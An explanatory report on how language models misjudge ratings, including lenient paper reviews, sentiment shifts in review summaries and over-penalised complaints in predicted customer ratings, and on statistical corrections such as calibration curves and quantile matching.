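Models are lenient on some tasks. In *Gen-Review*, Demetrio, Apruzzese and colleagues (2025) used models from OpenAI's GPT-4o family to write 81,850 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Of the about 27,000 reviews written from a neutral prompt, only 35 gave a 5, just below the acceptance threshold, and nearly all the others recommended acceptance. The most common score was 8, a clear acceptance, although the conference rejects most papers.

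The scores were also easy to change. When the prompt asked for a "negative" review of the same papers, every score fell into the rejection range, usually at 4. That one word had a much larger effect than the half-point or one-point biases in most of the other studies.

Results for newer models are mixed. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) compared three models with human reviewers on 300 ICLR papers. Equal numbers had been rejected, accepted as posters, and accepted for talks, which are a higher honour than posters. These are the median scores.

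| Reviewer | Rejected | Poster | Talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 4 | 5.33 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 8 | 8 |

Gemini was more generous than the human reviewers throughout. GPT-5.4 and Claude were significantly harsher than the reviewers only on the papers accepted for talks. None of the three models gave posters and talks significantly different scores, so GPT-5.4 and Claude may have been harsher on the best papers because they failed to distinguish them from the posters.

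These results rule out a general tendency for language models to score everything too low. They are weaker evidence about complaints in customers' comments, because the models were giving their own ratings of papers rather than predicting a customer's rating. A model could rate a paper generously and still misjudge how much a slow queue bothered a baseball fan.

### Positive summaries and training for politeness

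Review summaries are another apparent counterexample. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, report that people were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a model's summary of a review than after reading the review itself. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* attributes this to the summaries' positive framing.

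The experiment's 70 participants said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading a summary and 52% after reading the original. But the researchers had picked summaries with extreme changes of sentiment, for example from negative to positive. The experiment shows how much such a change can affect whether people say they would buy a product, but it did not measure how often summaries become more positive.

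An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), gives those figures for 1,000 Amazon reviews. GPT-4o-mini labelled each review and its summary as positive, neutral or negative. The changes in each direction add up to the following shares of all summaries.

| Model that wrote the summary | More favourable than the review | Less favourable than the review |
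|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.9% | 8.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.5% | 8.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.6% | 7.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | 10.7% | 23.8% |

Three of the models changed the sentiment about equally often in each direction, and Phi-3-mini mostly made it less favourable. The most common change for all four was from positive to neutral. Negative reviews may still have been more likely to change than positive ones, because Amazon has far fewer of them. If 15% of the reviews were negative (an invented share), GPT-3.5 Turbo would have made about a third of those sound better. A single sentiment label is also a crude measure for reviews that mix praise with complaints.

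The summaries therefore offer only weak evidence of a positive bias. Even a strong bias in summaries would not rule out an over-penalty in predicted ratings, because a model could write kindly about a complaint and still take off too many points for it. Developers train assistants partly on which replies people prefer, and people may prefer courteous ones. That training mainly affects wording that someone will read, and a predicted rating is a number describing another person's opinion, which leaves little room for courtesy.

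The scoring studies do not show such a clean split between writing and scoring. The models in *Gen-Review* gave generous scores along with their written reviews, while the models in the essay study, which were also instruction-trained, gave students harsh marks. Models may score more generously when they also have to write something for the person they are judging, but this is only a guess because the two studies used different models and tasks.

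Researchers could test this by asking a model for only the rating in some runs, and for a reply to the customer followed by the rating in others. Running the base model on the same comments would show whether politeness hides a negative bias that existed before instruction training. If so, instruction training should make the written replies warmer without changing the complaint penalty in the predicted ratings.

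## Whether to correct the predicted rating

A company can correct predictions that are too low without knowing the cause, as long as it has reported ratings for some comments to compare them with. But the cause determines which errors remain after the correction, and whether those errors matter depends on how the company intends to use the predictions.

| Remedy | What it can correct | What it leaves | What it requires |
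|---|---|---|---|
| Add a constant | The average error | Errors that vary with the prediction or the comment | A small set of rated comments |
| Fit a calibration curve | The average error at each predicted rating | Differences between comments with the same prediction | Up to a few hundred rated comments |
| Adjust comments with complaints separately | An extra shortfall on those comments | Differences between one complaint and another | Rated comments with reliable complaint labels |
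| Tell the model the base rate | A wrong assumed average | An over-penalty | Only the overall distribution of ratings |
| Give the model rated examples | Possibly any of the causes | Hard to predict | A few rated comments |
| Average over the model's score probabilities | Bunching on a few scores | An over-penalty or a wrong assumed average | Access to the probabilities |
| Compare comments in pairs | Trouble choosing a number | An over-penalty | Many comparisons, and rated comments to set the level |

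### Constants and calibration curves

Kucia and colleagues recommend the simplest remedy for essay marking. People mark a small set of essays. The developer then calculates the average difference between the model's marks and theirs, and subtracts it from the model's marks.

In the first baseball study, the predicted ratings were about one point too low on average, so the obvious constant to add is 1. Here is how adding it changes two of GPT-4.1's predictions.

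| Predicted rating | Average reported rating | Prediction plus 1 | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7.4 | 7 | −0.4 |
| 10 | 9.9 | 11 | +1.1 |

Adding the constant raises a predicted 6 too little and turns an almost perfect prediction of 10 into an 11, which is not on the scale. Capping the result at 10 would make a predicted 9 indistinguishable from a predicted 10. It would also leave the average at least 0.15 points too low, because GPT-4.1 correctly predicted a 10 for about a fifth of all fans and those predictions can't rise.

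A calibration curve, such as the lookup table Hong and colleagues suggest, replaces each predicted rating with the average reported rating for texts that received that prediction, so a 6 becomes 7.4 and a 10 becomes 9.9. They advise trying this before rewording the prompt. In their second study, for predictions from 4 to 8, the average reported rating was 0.7 to 2.2 points higher than the prediction. A common way to fit the curve is isotonic regression, which never gives a higher prediction a lower corrected rating.

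The curve narrows the range of ratings. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used isotonic regression on models that scored medical diagnoses more strictly than expert panels did. This removed the average difference but moved the scores closer together, because they all rose while the maximum stayed at 5. In baseball, predictions of 6 and 10 would end up 2.5 points apart instead of 4.

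Whether that matters depends on the use. A well-fitted curve would give all five fans in the earlier food queue example an 8. Their average would be right, but a club counting fans who gave a 5 or less would miss the one who did. For this reason, *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (Morandi, 2026) treats recovering the average, scoring each item accurately and matching the spread of scores as separate goals.

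Quantile matching is meant to correct the spread of the predicted ratings. It gives the lowest tenth of predictions the ratings that the lowest tenth of customers gave, and so on up the scale. *Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) compared its version of quantile matching with 16 other corrections on five collections of AI answers that people had scored from 1 to 5. When tested on data not used to fit them, 14 of the 17 methods significantly reduced the error. Quantile matching cut the typical absolute error by 31%, to 0.53 points, and came closer than the other methods to the spread of human scores.

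Correcting the predicted ratings did not improve how the models ranked the answers. The median rank correlation with human scores was 0.494 both before and after correction. The correction curve never falls, so it can't move a lower-ranked customer above a higher-ranked one. If a model ranks a happy customer who has a complaint below a less happy customer who has none, correction can't fix that mistake.

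Correcting a model that has no consistent bias can also make its predictions worse. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) subtracted each model's average bias from its judgements of emotion in texts. This narrowed the gap between the models' answers and people's by 9.5% for a GPT model and 11.3% for Llama, but could widen it for Qwen3-8B, whose errors were already fairly balanced.

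### A separate adjustment for complaints

Two invented comments show why a constant does not remove an over-penalty. Suppose fans who write comments like these give the average ratings in the table, and human readers estimate the same averages.

| Comment | Average reported rating | Predicted rating | Prediction plus 1.25 | Separate adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Good game, decent seats." | 8.0 | 7.5 | 8.75 | 8.0 |
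| "Good game, decent seats, slow line for hot dogs." | 7.5 | 5.5 | 6.75 | 7.5 |

The complaint lowers the readers' estimate by 0.5 points and the model's by 2, an over-penalty of 1.5. The model's predictions are too low by 1.25 points on average, and adding that amount to both brings the mean signed error to zero. But the two predictions are still 2 points apart, so the over-penalty is still 1.5. The prediction for the first comment is now 0.75 points too high, and the prediction for the second is 0.75 too low. Adding 0.5 to the original prediction for the first comment and 2 to the original for the second corrects both.

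A calibration curve has the same weakness whenever comments with and without complaints receive the same prediction. One more term would separate them:

corrected rating = curve(predicted rating) + *e* × complaint

As before, *complaint* is 1 if a comment contains a complaint and 0 otherwise, and *e* is the extra adjustment applied when it is 1. Because the developer fits *e* to reported ratings, it also corrects for happy fans who don't mention what went well. A large *e* would therefore be useful for correction but would not prove that the model over-penalises complaints.

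Nobody seems to have tested this adjustment on customer comments, but similar ones have worked elsewhere. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) corrected models that predict which of two answers a person will prefer. Correcting the models' confidence separately for each group of cases, such as those where one answer was longer, beat a single overall correction in all 14 comparisons. Specifying which groups to consider lowered the length-related error by a further 32% on average. The method's guarantees are weaker for rare groups, so an unusual kind of complaint would be hard to correct for.

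*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) describes a procedure that would suit ratings better. It combines the model's score with a feature of the text, then fits a rising curve to the combination. When the feature was answer length, the procedure improved the ranking while keeping the average correct. A complaint label could replace length.

The extra gain from including text features in the correction may be small. In *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025) corrected the judgements of six models, including GPT-4.1, using 20 to 320 human labels. Adding features such as length and sentiment could improve the predictions, but most of the improvement came from the correction without them. The models were judging AI answers, though, where complaints presumably matter less than in a customer survey.

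### Changing what the model is asked

Telling the model the base rate is easy because it requires no rated comments, only the overall distribution of ratings. A baseball prompt could state that the average is 7.68 and that 49% of fans give a 9 or 10. This should help most with vague comments, but it would probably leave a real over-penalty in place. It could also raise predictions for miserable fans, as the reworded prompt did.

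Rated examples can show the model how fans use the scale, what a typical rating is and how little a slow line matters to most of them. Hong and colleagues did not test this, and results from other studies are mixed. Licht and colleagues found that adding five randomly chosen examples usually helped models put political texts in the right order, but sometimes made the scores less accurate. When Llama 3.1 8B scored texts for grandstanding, the examples raised the rank correlation from 0.57 to 0.61 but more than doubled the typical error. Maia Polo and colleagues found that examples in the prompt did poorly compared with their statistical correction.

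A model assigns a probability to every possible score before it writes one down. Averaging over them uses information that a single answer discards:

predicted rating = Σ *k* × P(*k*)

If a model gives a 60% probability to a 5, 25% to a 7 and 15% to a 9, its most likely answer is 5 but its average is 6.1. Averaging changes the prediction little when a model puts nearly all the probability on one score, as Llama 3.3 70B often did. It can only lower a predicted 10, because 10 is the highest score. Some models write "10" as two tokens, which is why Licht and colleagues used a scale of 1 to 9. When they tried GPT-4o, the probability of at least one score was missing for more than 90% of texts, because OpenAI's interface returned only the 20 most likely tokens.

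A model can also compare comments in pairs, choosing which of two fans sounds more satisfied without giving a number. A statistical model then turns many such choices into a position for each comment. The positions give an order but not a rating, so a company still needs some rated comments to place them on the scale. Ten thousand comments make about 50 million pairs, but a sample of them is enough. In Licht and colleagues' tests, prompted models generally ordered texts at least as well by scoring each one separately, with the possible scores averaged by their probabilities, as by comparing pairs. Pairwise comparison also would not remove an over-penalty, because the model would too often choose the comment without a complaint.

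### Checking the correction

A correction always looks good on the data used to fit it, so the company needs to test it on other comments, preferably from later months or different venues. It should check the mean signed error at each predicted rating, and separately for comments with and without complaints. Fitting the correction need not take many rated examples. Subasic and colleagues found that when they stopped after 200, a method's error was typically only 5% or 6% above the lowest it achieved.

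A correction needs to be refitted for each new model and each new population. With the same reworded prompt, the average shortfall was 0.83 points for GPT-4.1 and 1.09 for GPT-5.2, so a constant fitted to GPT-4.1 would leave GPT-5.2's predictions about a quarter of a point too low. On the consumer-goods support conversations, GPT-4.1 showed no average bias, so the baseball correction would have made its predictions too high.

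Even within one population, the right constant to add to predicted ratings can change if the model over-penalises complaints. Suppose the model rates comments with a complaint 1.5 points too low because of this, and a new parking charge raises the share of such comments from 30% to 50%. The gap between the average predicted and actual ratings would grow by 0.3 points, and a company tracking predicted ratings would overestimate the fall in satisfaction.

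Only about 6% of the consumer-goods conversations ended with a rating, and a correction based on those may not suit the other 94%. The customers who gave no rating are the ones a company most wants to know about, but their predicted ratings are the hardest to check. Asking a random sample of them for a rating would help, though some would not reply.

### Finding happy and unhappy customers

Many uses need only a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to contact a customer. Hong and colleagues tested how well the predictions identified fans who gave top ratings (9 or 10) and fans who gave low ones (0 to 4).

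| Prompt and model | Predicted top ratings that were right | Top raters found | Low flags that were right | Unhappy fans found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, GPT-4.1 | 95% | 73% | 56% | 96% |
| Reworded, GPT-4.1 | 94% | 77% | 57% | 94% |
| Reworded, GPT-4.1-mini | 96% | 61% | 55% | 96% |
| Reworded, GPT-5.2 | 94% | 74% | 56% | 96% |

When a model predicted a top rating, it was nearly always right, but it missed between 23% and 39% of the fans who gave one. Low predictions had the opposite problem. With the reworded prompt, GPT-4.1 missed about 70 of the roughly 1,200 unhappy fans, but it also predicted low ratings for around 850 fans who had given a 5 or more.

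A model that rarely predicts a 9 or 10 will usually be right when it does. The accuracy of the predicted top ratings is therefore poor evidence that the reworded prompt corrects a bias against negative wording, though Hong and colleagues take it as such. The original prompt did slightly better on this measure, and GPT-4.1-mini, which had the largest shortfall, did best.

A company can reduce false alarms by lowering the cut-off, for example by flagging only fans with a predicted rating of 3 or less, but it would then miss more unhappy fans. A calibration curve doesn't improve this trade-off because it keeps fans in the same order. Adjusting for complaints could change that order and therefore who gets flagged.

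### Keeping both numbers

Some of the false alarms may be useful. One fan found their ticketed section closed and said they felt frustrated and embarrassed. GPT-4.1 predicted a rating of 1, but the fan had given a 5. As Hong and colleagues point out, flagging this fan is a mistake if the club wants to contact fans who gave low ratings, but correct if it wants to contact fans who had a problem worth fixing.

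They call a high rating with a critical comment "fragile satisfaction" and suggest that a widening gap between predicted and reported ratings could be a sign of trouble before a club's ratings fall. The idea of fragile satisfaction is sound, because a fan who gives a 10 and calls the parking a rip-off has given the club information that the rating leaves out. The use of the gap as a warning is speculative, because neither baseball study followed fans over time.

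The gap is also an indirect way to find problems, because it includes the model's errors as well as the complaint. It can widen just because the company switched models. Asking the model to list the problems in each comment would be more direct, and would work for customers who never gave a rating.

A company can correct the predicted ratings and still keep the gap between them and the reported ratings. A curve fitted to the baseball surveys would raise the prediction for the fan who wrote about parking from 5 to between 5.7 and 7.2, still well below the reported 10. The company can store the reported rating, the original prediction and the corrected one, and use the corrected one whenever it needs an estimate of satisfaction.

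### When a prediction replaces the customer's verdict

Predictions that are too low do the most damage when people use them to make decisions about a person or a business. Kucia and colleagues warn that uncorrected marks from the harshest models would substantially undervalue students' work.

Support staff could be judged unfairly in a similar way. In the consumer-goods conversations, many of the worst predictions were either too low for agents who politely passed a customer on or too high for courteous agents who didn't do what the customer had asked. A manager who relied on the predictions would mark down some helpful agents and reward some unhelpful ones. Adding a constant to every prediction wouldn't fix this, because the average error was already close to zero.

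Over-penalising complaints can also distort rankings. Suppose customers of two restaurants are equally satisfied, but one restaurant asks what it could improve, so 40% of its comments contain a complaint, compared with 10% at the other. If the model rates each comment with a complaint 1.5 points too low, the first restaurant's average predicted rating would be 0.45 points below the second's. If every restaurant's predictions were one point too low, the ranking would not change. Anyone using predicted ratings to compare staff or businesses therefore needs to check the errors separately for each of them, and to use the customers' own ratings where there are enough.
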